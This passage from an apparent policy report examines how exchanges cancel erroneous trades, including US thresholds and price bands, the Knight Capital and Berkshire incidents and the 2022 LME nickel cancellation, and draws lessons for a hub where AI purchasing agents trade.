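| One to four | Up to $25 | 10% or more |
| One to four | Above $25, up to $50 | 5% or more |
| One to four | Above $50 | 3% or more |
| Five to 19 | Any | 10% or more |
| 20 or more | Any | 30% or more |

The SEC said the percentages came from a deliberate joint effort by the exchanges and FINRA, but it gave no calculation behind them. Wider thresholds for larger events are easy to justify in general terms, although the reasons don't explain why a threshold should be 30% in particular. If one share jumps while the rest of the market is calm, somebody has probably made a mistake. If 20 shares fall together, the fall may reflect real news, and cancelling every trade more than a few per cent from the earlier price would undo a large part of the day's business.

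A separate rule covered shares subject to a circuit breaker. Since June 2010, exchanges had paused trading in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more in five minutes, but a few trades could still happen before every exchange had stopped. The exchanges judged these late trades against the price that had triggered the pause, using the 10%, 5% and 3% thresholds. If a $40 share fell to $36 and triggered a pause, the exchange would cancel a late sale only if the price was $34.20 or less. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, objected that this roughly doubled the range in which bad trades would stand. The SEC replied that cancelling a trade is an extreme step, suitable only when the price was so far from the market that both parties "should have been on notice".

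An officer of the exchange makes the decision. When fewer than five stocks are involved and trading has not been paused, the officer can also consider other circumstances, such as recent news about the company or a computer fault. The 2010 rules removed that discretion for larger events. They also deleted a clause that let exchanges depart from the percentages because of "extraordinary market conditions".

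Under the NYSE's *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC*, as amended in 2022, a party that disagrees with a decision has 30 minutes from learning of it to appeal. The appeal panel consists of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a deputy, and representatives of two member firms with no link to either party. A party that loses its appeal pays $500. Parties cannot appeal when several exchanges have ruled together on so many trades that the market needs the decision to be final immediately, but they can still take their dispute to arbitration.

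Suppose a share last traded at $30 and a broker's typing error sells 1,000 shares at $28.20, 6% lower. If nothing else unusual is happening, the threshold is 5%, or $28.50. The sale price is below that, so the exchange can cancel the trade if the broker asks in time. But if more than 20 other stocks also have suspect trades in the same five minutes, the threshold becomes 30%, or $21. The sale then stands, and the error costs the broker $1,800.

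This feature could invite manipulation. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned that someone might deliberately cause an erroneous trade in one more stock to move the whole event from the 10% threshold to the 30% one, which would let bad trades in all the other stocks stand. The SEC answered that it would pursue illegal manipulation and adjust the thresholds if they encouraged it. A hub for AI agents should take the risk more seriously, because software can search a rule for such jumps repeatedly and with little effort.

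Other critics had concerns besides the threshold. Four firms asked the exchanges to correct the price of a trade instead of cancelling it, since a cancellation can leave a trader with only half of a hedged position. The asset manager BlackRock worried that exchanges still had too much freedom in choosing the reference price. Wellington Management, another investment firm, thought the exchanges should prevent bad trades and cancel them only in extraordinary cases.

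### When the last price is wrong

A test based on the last sale is reliable only if that sale was correctly priced. In June 2010, before the new rules took effect, an error gave several brokerage firms ten times the correct number of preferred shares in US Bancorp, a bank. According to Bloomberg Law, investors traded the shares for three days at around $80 instead of about $800. Each sale was close in price to the one before it, so comparing it with the last sale would not have revealed the error.

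The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced in July that the trades would stand, because its rules required it to act by the start of the next trading day. Four days later it filed a new interpretation that counted all three days as a single event, and it cancelled the trades. This result was probably fairer, but the NYSE had changed a rule retroactively, only weeks after the exchanges had promised more certainty.

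The SEC (2014) later approved a permanent version for all the exchanges. If a series of trades over one or more days is based on the same "fundamentally incorrect or grossly misinterpreted issuance information", an officer must cancel them all, regardless of the percentage thresholds. The officer cannot cancel a trade under this rule once it reaches its settlement date, when the shares and money are due to change hands.

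The NYSE's rules now also allow an officer to replace a misleading reference price with the share's "theoretical value" in certain cases. For example, if a share closes at $100 and then splits into two, the last sale is $100 but the sensible reference is $50. The officer can calculate that value from the terms of the split without waiting for a market price.

### Blocking bad prices before they become trades

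The approach Wellington favoured has largely replaced cancellation during the trading day. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a system called "limit up-limit down", which sets a price band for each share, with a lower and an upper limit that move with the market. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), exchanges must prevent trades outside the band, and the exchange that lists the share must pause trading if the market remains stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The price can still follow a real change in value, but more slowly, which gives people time to notice.

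A simpler version is due to begin on 6 December 2026 for overnight trading, between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. It uses two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a share closed at $30 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. was at $32, it could trade overnight at any price from $24 to $38.40. Using two prices reduces the risk of basing the limits on an outdated closing price when news arrives in the evening. Trading does not pause automatically at night, because there may be too few traders to find a better price during a pause.

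In 2022 the exchanges cut back their cancellation rules on the grounds that the bands already gave similar protection in the main session, as an SEC notice from that year records. TXSE's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), published by the new Texas Stock Exchange in July, sets out the current position, which is much the same on the other US exchanges. A trade inside the price band stands. An exchange reviews a daytime trade only in a few situations:

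- The share is outside the price-band system.
- The bands were unavailable, a fault at the exchange let through a trade outside them, or the trade happened after a halt.
- The reference price itself was clearly wrong, either because of an event such as a split or new issue or because trading resumed after a pause without an auction.

The mistaken sale at $28.20 would therefore turn out differently today. If the lower limit of the band were $28.50, the exchange would block the sale and the broker would lose nothing. If the limit were $28, the sale would go through and the broker could not normally get it cancelled. Either way, the buyer would know at once whether it had a deal.

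Exchanges can still cancel trades as a fallback when the bands are absent or less reliable. The NYSE keeps percentage thresholds for its early session, and those for single stocks are double the daytime level. Nasdaq intends to rely on its clearly erroneous rules in its new night session, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026).

### How the rules worked in three failures

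On 1 August 2012, before the price bands were in use, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the exchanges in about 45 minutes. Because the error involved about 150 stocks, the 2010 rules set the threshold at 30%, and few of the prices had moved that far. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, although nobody doubted that the orders were a mistake. The rest of the trades stood, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

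The exchanges had little room to cancel more of Knight's trades. In 2010 the SEC had made clear that the special provision for computer failures covered an exchange's own systems, not its users'. Knight's trading partners had bought and sold at believable prices and could not have known that the orders were unintended. The rules were designed to cancel trades at prices the market should not have produced, so they offered little help to a firm that had made millions of bad trades at fairly ordinary prices. The manufacturer with the wrong valves is in much the same position.

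On 24 January 2023, a system problem at the NYSE caused a group of shares to start trading without the opening auction that normally sets their first price. Some trades took place before the price bands existed. Bloomberg's *NYSE Says Certain Orders Will Be Canceled After System Issue* (2023) reported that the NYSE had identified more than 250 affected stock symbols and would cancel trades beyond a set distance from the reference price. For each share, the exchange listed when the bands had arrived and the prices beyond which it would cancel trades. This gave traders a much clearer basis than in 2010 for working out what would happen to their trades, though a trader who got a poor price inside the listed range still had to accept it.

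On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands led to trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company, had been trading at more than $600,000 each but appeared to trade at $185.10. The NYSE cancelled the trades at these low prices. During the pause, however, some customers of the brokerage firm Interactive Brokers had sent orders to buy at whatever the market price would be, apparently hoping to pay about $185. When trading resumed, some of them paid more than $700,000 a share. Interactive Brokers asked unsuccessfully for these trades to be cancelled too, and lost about $48 million.

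Those buyers had relied on false trades that the exchange later cancelled, but they had bought at prices the market produced after the pause. Cancelling the false trades did not help them. Similarly, correcting a false price on a hub would not help purchasing agents that had already relied on it to place orders elsewhere.

### What an agent's order could be compared with

A widely traded share has a public price that changes by the second. The price of forty valves is less certain, and deleting a file or changing a password has no market price. However, the NYSE's definition of a clearly erroneous trade goes beyond its percentage thresholds to cover an obvious error in any term, including the quantity and identity of what was traded. In the valve order, the agent bought the wrong item at an ordinary price, so a hub would need a reference for what the agent should have bought as well as what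 it should have paid.

There is no standard reference for measuring agents' errors, and it is unclear how well the possible ones would work. The table compares three obvious candidates with a fourth that resembles the NYSE's theoretical value.

| Reference | Likely false alarm | Likely miss | Valve order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the user signed | An urgent order slightly over an old budget | Any mistake within the limits | Missed |
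| Quotes from other sellers | A fair premium for fast delivery or better quality | The wrong item at the normal price | Missed |
| The agent's past orders | The first order for a new machine | A mistake the agent has made before | Caught only if earlier orders had the right thread |
| Specification of the job | A suitable substitute missing from the parts list | A requirement nobody wrote down | Caught if the specification includes the thread |

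Signed limits are the easiest to check because the hub can compare each order with them without any market data. Before the agent starts work, the user signs a statement of what the agent may buy, the most it may spend and when its authority ends. The limits are hard to choose, however. The manufacturer's $20,000 limit allowed a mistaken $12,000 order. A $10,000 limit would have stopped that order, but also every correct order above $10,000.

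A private limit is also invisible to the other party. A buyer who gets a share for one cent has reason to expect the exchange to cancel the sale, but a supplier that receives a $12,000 order cannot know that the customer's limit was $10,000 unless someone tells it. The hub could solve this by rejecting any order over the limit before it confirms the deal. The limit would then work like a price band, and the supplier would never start packing an order that the hub was about to cancel.

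An order that an agent sends after the user has revoked its authority is a simple case for the same reason. Under rules that the SEC approved in 2014, exchanges cancel trades that a technical fault lets through during a trading halt, whatever their price, because those trades should never have happened. A hub could likewise treat the agent's order as void, and it would need only reliable times for the revocation and the order. This rule would produce few false alarms, but it would miss every mistake an agent made while it still had permission.

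Quotes from other sellers are the closest substitute for a last sale. Suppose five other suppliers were asking $285, $295, $300, $310 and $330 for the valve that the manufacturer's agent bought for $300. The middle quote would be $300, and a 10% threshold would flag any price of $330 or more. That would catch a $3,000 payment caused by a misplaced decimal point, but it would also flag a legitimate purchase from the most expensive supplier, which might be the only one able to deliver the next morning. The threshold for ordinary goods would have to be wider than for shares because valves of the same size, unlike Accenture shares, can differ in quality and delivery time.

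Quotes can also be fake, or as meaningless as the stub quotes of 2010. A supplier that wanted to keep an overpriced sale could raise the reference price by posting several high quotes under other names. Using the middle quote limits the effect of a single fake, and counting only offers that a seller must honour would make fakes expensive. For custom goods there may be no other quotes, and the hub would need another way to set the reference price.

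The agent's own history can reveal errors unrelated to price. If the manufacturer had bought forty valves every quarter, all with the same thread, the new part number would stand out, as would an order for 400. But a history is only useful if most of it was correct. After three orders with the wrong thread, a fourth would look normal, just as each sale of US Bancorp shares at $80 matched the one before. A new agent has no history to compare its orders with. When a developer updates the model behind an agent, the agent may choose different suppliers or order sizes for good reasons, and the hub would then receive many false alarms.

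A specification is the most direct way to catch the valve error. The user would attach the machine's model number to the order, and the hub would compare the valve's thread with the machine's parts list. The hub would derive the right answer from the terms of the task rather than from earlier trades, as an officer does when calculating the value of a split share. Because the user has to do more work and somebody has to keep the parts list accurate, this would be worthwhile for costly or repeated purchases, but few people would do it for a small order such as a box of pens.

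Even a good test would produce many false alarms if mistakes were rare. Suppose a hub handles 100,000 purchases a day, of which 100 are mistakes. A test that catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other purchases would flag 1,079, of which 999 would be sound. If the hub cancelled everything it flagged, it would undo more than twelve sound purchases for every mistake.

The hub should therefore use a low threshold for asking the buyer to confirm an order and a much higher one for cancelling a completed sale. Asking before settlement causes a short delay, while cancelling afterwards burdens a seller that may have done nothing wrong. Cancelling would be easiest to justify when the seller could have recognised the error from the order itself, such as a price with an extra zero.

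The hub would also have to decide how to handle hundreds of suspect orders at once. Exchanges cancel fewer trades in a large event, partly because a fall across many shares may be genuine. With AI agents, many suspect orders at once may sometimes be stronger evidence of an error. If 500 agents built on the same model all order the wrong valve within minutes of an update, a single fault in the update is the most likely explanation. But if agents from many developers all start buying heaters, the orders may be a genuine response to cold weather. The hub could only tell these cases apart if it recorded which model and version each agent was using, and it would have to publish in advance how that information would change the threshold.

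## Cancelling a whole morning of trades: London nickel in March 2022

The US rules let an exchange cancel a trade when its price looks like a mistake. But in March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's main market for industrial metals, cancelled more than seven hours of nickel trades because its managers feared that some firms trading there could not pay what they would owe if the trades stood. A hub for AI agents could face a similar choice. If hundreds of agents bid up the price of a scarce part, every order might be what its buyer intended, but letting them all stand might bankrupt suppliers that had already promised the part at a lower price.

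### How nickel became so expensive

The LME's busiest nickel contract is a future, an agreement to buy or sell nickel at a fixed price for delivery in three months. A firm that has sold more futures than it has bought holds a short position, which gains if the price falls and loses if it rises. The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, guarantees the contracts. As prices move, it makes margin calls on its members, mostly banks and brokers, demanding money to cover losses on open positions. The members in turn collect from their clients.

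If a firm has sold futures for 1,000 tonnes at $20,000 a tonne, it has lost $10 million on paper when the market price reaches $30,000, and $60 million when it reaches $80,000. It must cover the loss in cash at once, even if it owns the nickel and plans to deliver it in three months. LME Clear gives its members an hour to meet most margin calls during the day.

Tsingshan, a Chinese maker of stainless steel and nickel alloy, held a very large short position. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024), a working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, gives estimates of 100,000 to 300,000 tonnes. Only about a fifth of it was on the LME. The rest was in private contracts with banks, which the exchange could not fully see. Several other firms also had large short positions.

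After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, traders feared losing Russian nickel, and the price rose. Firms with short positions had to pay more margin or buy futures to close them. Their buying pushed the price up further, which led to larger margin calls and more forced buying, a cycle known as a short squeeze.

On Monday 7 March, nickel rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $50,300 by the close of electronic trading at 6.59pm. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports these figures in its *Final Notice* (2025), in which it fined the LME for weak controls. The exchange had set the official closing price at $48,075 earlier that afternoon. LME Clear demanded more than $7 billion in margin that day, and several members paid late. Some members asked for a price cap. An LME committee considered one but decided against it, partly because the prevailing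 view was that the price would fall when trading resumed.

### The night the price doubled

The LME already had its own price bands. By the early hours of 8 March, one band limited the gap between consecutive trades to $540, and a wider one limited total movement to $6,000 an hour. The staff who ran the bands saw them mainly as protection against typing errors and faulty trading programs. When traders complained that the system was rejecting orders they meant to place, the staff widened the bands or switched them off. They had done this in volatile markets for several years without a written policy.

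| London time, 8 March | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00am | About $49,200 | Trading opens, with a small team in Hong Kong monitoring it |
| 4.49am | $60,000 | The team switches off the price bands |
| 5.44am | $70,000 | Trading continues without the bands |
| 6.08am | $101,365 | The price reaches its peak |
| 6.33am | $80,010 | The price has fallen back |
| 8.15am | Above $80,000 | The LME suspends nickel trading |
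| 12.05pm | No trading | The LME announces that it is cancelling all nickel trades since midnight |

In the 79 minutes after the team switched off the bands, the price rose by $41,365. At the earlier limit of $6,000 an hour, the same rise would have taken almost seven hours, and London managers would have been at work long before it ended. The team might have widened the limit again, so it is uncertain how long the rise would have taken. The FCA concluded that switching off the bands let the price rise much faster than it could have with them on.

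Two High Court judges had earlier taken the opposite view in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), the first of two judgments on the episode. They found that switching off the bands had "no real causative effect". An LME executive had told them that a trader whose order the system rejected could confirm it, and staff would then let it through. The FCA's account is more convincing because it covers the wider band, which the exchange had designed to slow sudden price movements of any kind. Even a short delay for each order would have mattered in a market rising by more than $1,000 a minute. The FCA attributed the squeeze itself mainly to the large private positions, not to the bands.

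The exchange had given its staff the wrong powers for a crisis. The Hong Kong team, usually two people, could remove the market's only automatic protection but could not suspend trading. Only senior managers in London could do that, and they were off duty. The team emailed its warnings to addresses that nobody monitored overnight. It had managers' telephone numbers, but nobody had told it to call them if the price kept rising.

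A day earlier, the Hong Kong team had asked its London colleagues whether the LME would consider a circuit breaker. The Shanghai Futures Exchange had just stopped nickel trading after a 12% rise. The London team replied that the LME did not do that.

Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5.30am and saw the price on his phone. By 5.50am he had concluded that the market was disorderly, because he knew of no news about nickel that could explain the rise. He and his colleagues suspended the market and cancelled the trades. They learned a day or so later that the price bands had been off.

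### Trades that both sides meant to make

These trades were deliberate. The Hong Kong team had switched off the bands because it believed that traders meant to pay the prices they were offering, and nobody at the LME later argued that the morning's trades were typing errors. The exchange did not use its separate rule for mistakes, under which a trader could ask the other side to agree to a cancellation, or the exchange could act under a published policy on erroneous trades.

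A test like the one US exchanges use would have caught few of these trades, because each price was usually close to the one before it. Even the jump that the FCA singles out, $5,300 between two trades eight seconds apart, was less than 8% of the price. If the exchange had instead compared every trade with the previous day's official close, using the 30% threshold that US exchanges adopted for their largest events, it would have cancelled trades at about $62,500 or more. Trades from the first few hours, when nickel cost less than $60,000, would have stood.

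The LME cancelled all of the morning's trades. None of the managers who spoke at the meeting that morning thought it was possible to identify when the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain went back to the last point when he was confident it had been orderly, the close on 7 March. Someone who bought nickel for about $50,000 just after the market opened lost the trade because of what others did hours later.

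Lawyers for two trading firms later suggested narrower cutoffs, such as when the price had risen 20% or when the exchange suspended its price bands. The judges saw no compelling case for either and thought the exchange's choice was rational. But no trader could have predicted the cutoff, so a firm that sold at 3am could not have known whether the exchange would cancel its trade.

### How much the exchange cancelled

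Published values of the cancelled trades range from $3.9 billion, which Heilbron cites from press reports as his lower figure, to the FCA's $13.373 billion. The High Court gives about $12 billion. All three are market or notional values, meaning the quantity of nickel multiplied by a price, so they probably cover different sets of trades. Heilbron notes that the total could be higher if it included trades that the two sides had agreed but LME Clear had not yet processed, which might explain why the FCA's figure is above the court's. This does not explain the much lower press figure. The FCA's figure is the best one to use because it is the most precise and comes from the regulator's own investigation.

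The notional value overstates how much money the cancellation moved from one side to the other. If a firm sold 100 tonnes at $80,000 a tonne, the trade had a notional value of $8 million. Measured against the official close of $48,075, the seller's gain and the buyer's loss were each about $3.2 million. Heilbron cites an estimate that the cancellation wiped out $1.3 billion in profits and losses across the market.

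### The choice on the morning of 8 March

At 9am, Chamberlain met at least 24 other executives online, and they talked for 52 minutes about what to do with the trades. One of them was Adrian Farnham, who ran the clearing house, LME Clear, and had to decide how to calculate the next margin call. The clearing house and the exchange are separate companies with the same owner.

One option was to let the trades stand and calculate margin from their prices. LME Clear's staff had worked out that members would then owe another $19.75 billion, and they expected at least five to default. LME Clear would have had to take over the defaulters' short positions and close them by buying nickel, which would have pushed the price up and caused more defaults. Farnham later called this a "death spiral". It could not have started while trading was suspended, but the clearing house would have faced it when the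 market reopened.

Another option was to let the trades stand but calculate margin from the previous day's close. This would have sharply reduced the extra margin, to $750 million according to the High Court or $570 million according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024). Farnham refused, arguing that nobody knew the true price of nickel that morning and that if it was above the previous close, LME Clear would hold too little money to cover a default. He also feared that members who had already paid record sums might be unable to meet even this smaller call.

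An expert for the trading firms thought Farnham's position was inconsistent. After cancelling the trades, LME Clear used the 7 March close to calculate margin for every remaining nickel position until the market reopened on 16 March. If that price was too low to protect the clearing house before the cancellation, it was hard to see why it was safe afterwards. The judges answered that the price was accurate for the end of 7 March but could not replace the unknown price on 8 March. They found Farnham's caution reasonable. This settles whether his decision was lawful, but the objection still has some force because the surviving positions were also at risk if nickel was really worth more.

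The executives also considered repricing the trades, as some US firms had wanted exchanges to do after the flash crash. They rejected this as unfair because the parties might never have traded at the new prices. That left cancellation as the only option. Members met that day's margin call without defaulting.

### What might have happened if the trades had stood

Heilbron sets out the LME's estimate of what would have happened if it had not cancelled the trades. Faced with $19.75 billion in margin calls, seven members would have defaulted, two more than the exchange had first expected. LME Clear would have lost about $2.6 billion disposing of their positions. Money that those members had already deposited would have covered roughly half. The rest would have used up the default fund, a pool of about $1.1 billion to which all members contribute, and left $220 million uncovered.

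LME Clear would then have asked the surviving members for $1.17 billion to cover the shortfall and refill the fund. That might have pushed another five into default, bringing the total to 12 of 45 members and adding $170 million in losses.

The estimate comes from documents the LME filed in court to defend the cancellation, so the exchange had an interest in showing that the alternative was terrible. Heilbron also thinks the estimate may be too pessimistic in assuming that LME Clear would refill the default fund at once, since such a fund exists partly to spare the surviving members a sudden demand for cash. If LME Clear had waited, some of the second group might not have defaulted.

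Heilbron separately used data that clearing houses must publish to check how far margin calls exceeded the deposits LME Clear already held against each account. In the first quarter of 2022, the largest excess on a single account was $2 billion, or 182% of the default fund. At a group of large clearing houses with similar risks, the largest excess had never passed 50% of the default fund. A member may still pay the excess, so it is not a default, but its size shows that the danger was real even if the exchange's count of defaults was too high.

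Neither calculation shows that cancellation was the only way to avoid the defaults. On 15 March, Tsingshan announced that its brokers had agreed to pause margin calls, and it also received emergency credit. Its most urgent problem seems to have been a shortage of cash, which suspending trading could ease by giving lenders time to act. But on the morning of 8 March, Chamberlain could not count on such a deal, and members could still trade other metals while their nickel debts remained unsettled.

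### Who gained and who lost

The cancellation helped holders of short positions. Those who had bought nickel that morning at $80,000 or more no longer had to pay that price. The rest also benefited, because the clearing house went back to a much lower price to calculate margin. Short positions in private contracts linked to the LME price could benefit in the same way. According to the reports that Heilbron collected, the exchange's measures together cut the margin that Tsingshan owed from about $15 billion to between $4.5 billion and $8 billion.

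The losers were firms that had sold at the high prices. Elliott, an investment firm, claimed that it had lost $456 million in profits, and Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed $15 million. Two groups of investors also sued. Elliott had begun buying options in 2021 that let it purchase nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne, because it expected the price to rise. The price did rise, and Elliott sold when other traders were desperate to buy.

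A metal producer can hold a short position to protect itself against a falling price, and a seller at $80,000 helps to end a squeeze by supplying what desperate buyers need, so the transfer was not simply from reckless firms to clever ones, or from speculators to industry. If such sellers expect the exchange to cancel their trades, they have less reason to sell in the next crisis. Heilbron also warns that a cancellation can pass the danger of default to the winning firms if they were relying on their trades to offset other risks.

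### What the courts decided

Elliott and Jane Street asked for a judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best choice. The LME is a private company, but it counted as a public body here because it regulates its own market under UK law. An exchange is generally immune from damages claims over its regulatory decisions, except for human rights claims, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024). The two firms therefore argued that the LME had unlawfully deprived them of their possessions, which human rights law protects.

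The exchange relied on its Trading Regulation 22.1, which lets it cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate". Both courts read the rule as applying only in exceptional cases, because the legislation behind it contains that limit. They agreed that 8 March was such a case. Lord Justice Males, who gave the main appeal judgment, called the price movement "a once in a generation event", as reported in Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*.

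Elliott argued that the LME could not use its power to cancel trades without first publishing a policy on when it would do so. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The requirement that Elliott cited applies to algorithmic trading, in which computers choose the terms of orders, and covers cancellations after a malfunction. Elliott had not traded that way. Males added that exceptional cases are hard to define in advance and that trying to do so might even be undesirable. Still, a hub whose customers are all software would be more like the markets that the requirement was written for, which must publish the timing and procedures of their cancellations and a way to resolve disputes.

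The High Court found that the LME had no duty to consult Elliott or Jane Street. The decision was urgent, the rules did not promise consultation, and neither firm was a member of the exchange, which made it harder to identify and contact everyone affected. The judges also accepted Chamberlain's view that each trader would only have argued for its own interests.

Elliott objected that Chamberlain had heard from the other side. Several members had phoned or written to him that morning about the margin calls, and at least one had urged him to cancel the trades. The High Court did not think this made the process unfair, since the members told him nothing he did not already know. Elliott raised the point again on appeal and lost the case. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Court of Appeal endorsed almost all of the lower court's conclusions.

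The practical argument against consultation would be weaker for a hub, which is directly connected to every agent involved and could send each one the same short questions and collect the answers within minutes. The hub would gain information that the LME lacked by asking whether each agent's owner could still pay its debts after a cancellation. It would be of little use to ask whether the agent wants its trade cancelled.

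The courts differed on whether Elliott's trades were possessions. Jane Street had traded on the electronic platform, and LME Clear had fully processed its contracts, so everyone accepted that they were its property. Elliott had agreed its trades with brokers in the LME's telephone-based market, and they had not finished clearing when trading stopped. The High Court held that Elliott did not yet have contracts to sell nickel, only agreements that obliged the other side to submit the details for clearing, which the other side had done.

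The Court of Appeal took a broader view, finding that the agreements had "clear economic value" and were possessions, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*. Elliott still lost because the exchange's power to cancel had been part of the bargain from the start.

Under the Court of Appeal's reasoning, even an agreed trade that is still waiting for clearing can be property, so a hub that plans to cancel trades before settlement needs to include that power in the terms members accept before trading. The High Court's reasoning might lead a hub to assume that unfinished trades have little legal protection.

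The High Court thought it "highly significant" that two experienced firms had agreed to the LME's rules. The Court of Appeal accepted that the rules bound them but said that this did not reduce their protection from unlawful decisions. A private hub for AI agents might not count as a public body, in which case its users would probably have to rely on the protections in their contracts.

### Whether traders still trusted the exchange

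Large US banks rated LME Clear as riskier after the episode, according to Heilbron, who used the estimates these banks report to their regulators. Before March 2022, the banks put LME Clear's chance of default at about 1%, below the average for clearing houses. In the next quarter, the estimate rose by half a percentage point relative to other clearing houses, which removed that advantage. LME Clear's credit rating fell by two and a half to three steps compared with the average.

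These figures are useful because they come from firms with money at stake, but they don't isolate the effect of the cancellation. The banks had also just learned that LME Clear's default fund was small compared with the losses it might face, and that the exchange could not see many of the largest positions. They might have made the same downgrades even if no trades had been cancelled.

Trading on the exchange declined after the episode. Heilbron links the decline to investors' persistent doubts about its nickel market, and mentions speculation that nickel trading might move to Chicago. The cancellation probably contributed, since a firm has less reason to trade if the exchange may take away its profit. But the LME had also closed the nickel market for eight days, reopened it with a 15% limit on daily price movements, and kept it closed during Asian hours until March 2023. Each of these measures,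 and the high cost of margin after the squeeze, would have reduced trading even without a cancellation.

Even so, in 2025 the FCA still described the exchange as the world's largest market in standardised futures on industrial metals. This suggests a large market can survive a mass cancellation, perhaps because traders have few good alternatives. The LME's prices are a worldwide reference for metals, which a producer cannot take with it if it leaves. A new hub for AI agents would not have this advantage. If its users could easily switch to another hub or deal with one another directly, a single disputed cancellation might drive them away.

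### Fixed rules and discretion

After the episode, the LME relied more on fixed price limits. If the 15% daily limit had applied on 8 March, the price could not have risen above about $55,300. The exchange would have rejected the trades at $80,000 and above, and the margin calls would have been much smaller. Like the price bands on US exchanges, such a limit means traders don't have to guess whether their trades will stand.

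A limit does not end a squeeze, though. Firms that need to buy may be unable to find a seller at the highest permitted price, and the rise may continue the next day. This was one reason LME managers resisted a halt on 7 March. But a delay gives the exchange time to find out which firms are in trouble and gives those firms time to raise cash, both of which the LME needed on 8 March.

Discretion is still useful in a crisis that nobody foresaw. A hub that could cancel trades only on a fixed list of grounds might have to let an unlisted fault bankrupt its members. But the hub could let people judge whether there is an emergency and still state in advance how far back a cancellation may reach and what moment it will use as the cutoff. As Heilbron points out, the LME's rule contains no time limit. A hub might specify that it will never cancel trades made more than two hours before a halt. An agent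 that had sold a part at 3am would then know by 5am that the sale was safe from a mass cancellation.

### When a hub judges its own emergency

The LME decided that there was an emergency, chose the remedy and later explained both decisions, largely from memory. Nobody took formal notes at the two meetings on 8 March, and the High Court thought that some passages in the executives' witness statements were attempts to reconstruct what they must have been thinking. The exchange also did not keep a reliable record of its price-band settings, so it had to piece together the night's changes later. Senior managers had known since about 9 March that the bands had been off, but the exchange did not tell the FCA until 19 May.

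A hub could avoid this fairly cheaply with software that records every change to a safety limit, including who made it and why, in a log that staff cannot edit. When someone switches off a limit, the software should also alert a person with the authority to stop the market. If someone had called Chamberlain at 4.49am, the exchange might have suspended trading at $60,000, and far fewer trades would have been in dispute.

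The hub should also separate the power to halt from the power to cancel. A halt is urgent and does not void any completed trade, so the staff on duty should be able to order one. Cancellation can wait a little longer. The LME announced the cancellation almost four hours after suspending the market, which would be enough time for a small outside panel to consider the evidence. The hub would have to pay panel members to be on call at all hours.

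Independence matters because the hub may have its own money at risk. LME Clear would have lost some of its own capital if enough members had defaulted, and the cancellation removed that risk. The High Court found that the LME had acted in the interests of the whole market, and there is no good reason to doubt it. But traders who lost millions had to take this largely on trust. The formal separation between the exchange and the clearing house did little to help them, because the two chief executives settled both questions in the same meeting.

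The exchange did not explain the decision well in its public notice. It called the events unprecedented and the cancellation appropriate, but did not mention the $19.75 billion in margin calls or the expected defaults. A hub may have to keep the names of weak members secret, because publishing them could cause the defaults it is trying to prevent. It could still publish the total sum at risk, the options it rejected and why it chose the cutoff.

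Outside review was slow and limited. The High Court ruled almost 21 months after the cancellation, and the Court of Appeal after 31 months. Both considered whether the decision was lawful and gave the exchange considerable discretion. After three years, the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million for poor controls and for not publishing policies on its price bands, but not for cancelling the trades.

A hub for AI agents would need a faster review, because its users may make thousands of further deals while they wait. Restoring the cancelled trades would help little after a few days, because prices would have changed and the parties would have replaced the deals they lost. It would be more practical to let the cancellation stand and allow the reviewer to award money to anyone the hub had treated unfairly.

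## Dealing with later transactions that relied on a cancelled one

By the time a hub cancels a sale, the buyer may already have resold what it bought. Suppose A's agent misreads a price list and sells B 100 machine parts at $60 each. B resells them to C at $90. When the hub discovers the mistake, the market price is back at $100 after a brief dip.

If the hub does nothing, B keeps its $3,000 gain. If it cancels only the first sale, B gets its $6,000 back but owes A 100 parts that C now has. Replacing them costs B $10,000, and C paid only $9,000, so B loses $1,000 instead. The table compares each party's result with what it would have been if every part had sold for $100.

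| What the hub does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$4,000 | +$3,000 | +$1,000 |
| Cancels the first sale only | $0 | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Cancels both sales | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lets both sales stand but raises the first price to $90 | −$1,000 | $0 | +$1,000 |

Cancelling both sales looks fairest only because the table stops at C. If C had already resold the parts to D at $95, C would have to buy replacements at $100 and lose $500. Wherever the hub stops cancelling, the last firm whose purchase it cancels loses the difference between the market price and its resale price. The loss is therefore smallest if the first resale the hub leaves in place was close to the market price.

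B may not deserve much sympathy, since a price 40% below normal should have made it suspicious. C paid only 10% less than normal, during a dip, and had little reason to suspect anything. A hub could reasonably protect C but not B.

### Letting later trades stand

*Cancelled Trades*, a rule of the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), covers trades on Canadian share markets that happened because of a cancelled trade's price or were allowed only because of it. Such a trade stands unless its buyer and seller both agree to cancel it or a CIRO official considers cancellation appropriate.

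Suppose a share normally trades at $100, and D has placed a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level, in this case $70. Someone sells the share at $60 by mistake, which triggers D's order, and E buys D's shares at $65. If the exchange then cancels the mistaken sale, D's sale still stands, and D has lost $35 a share.

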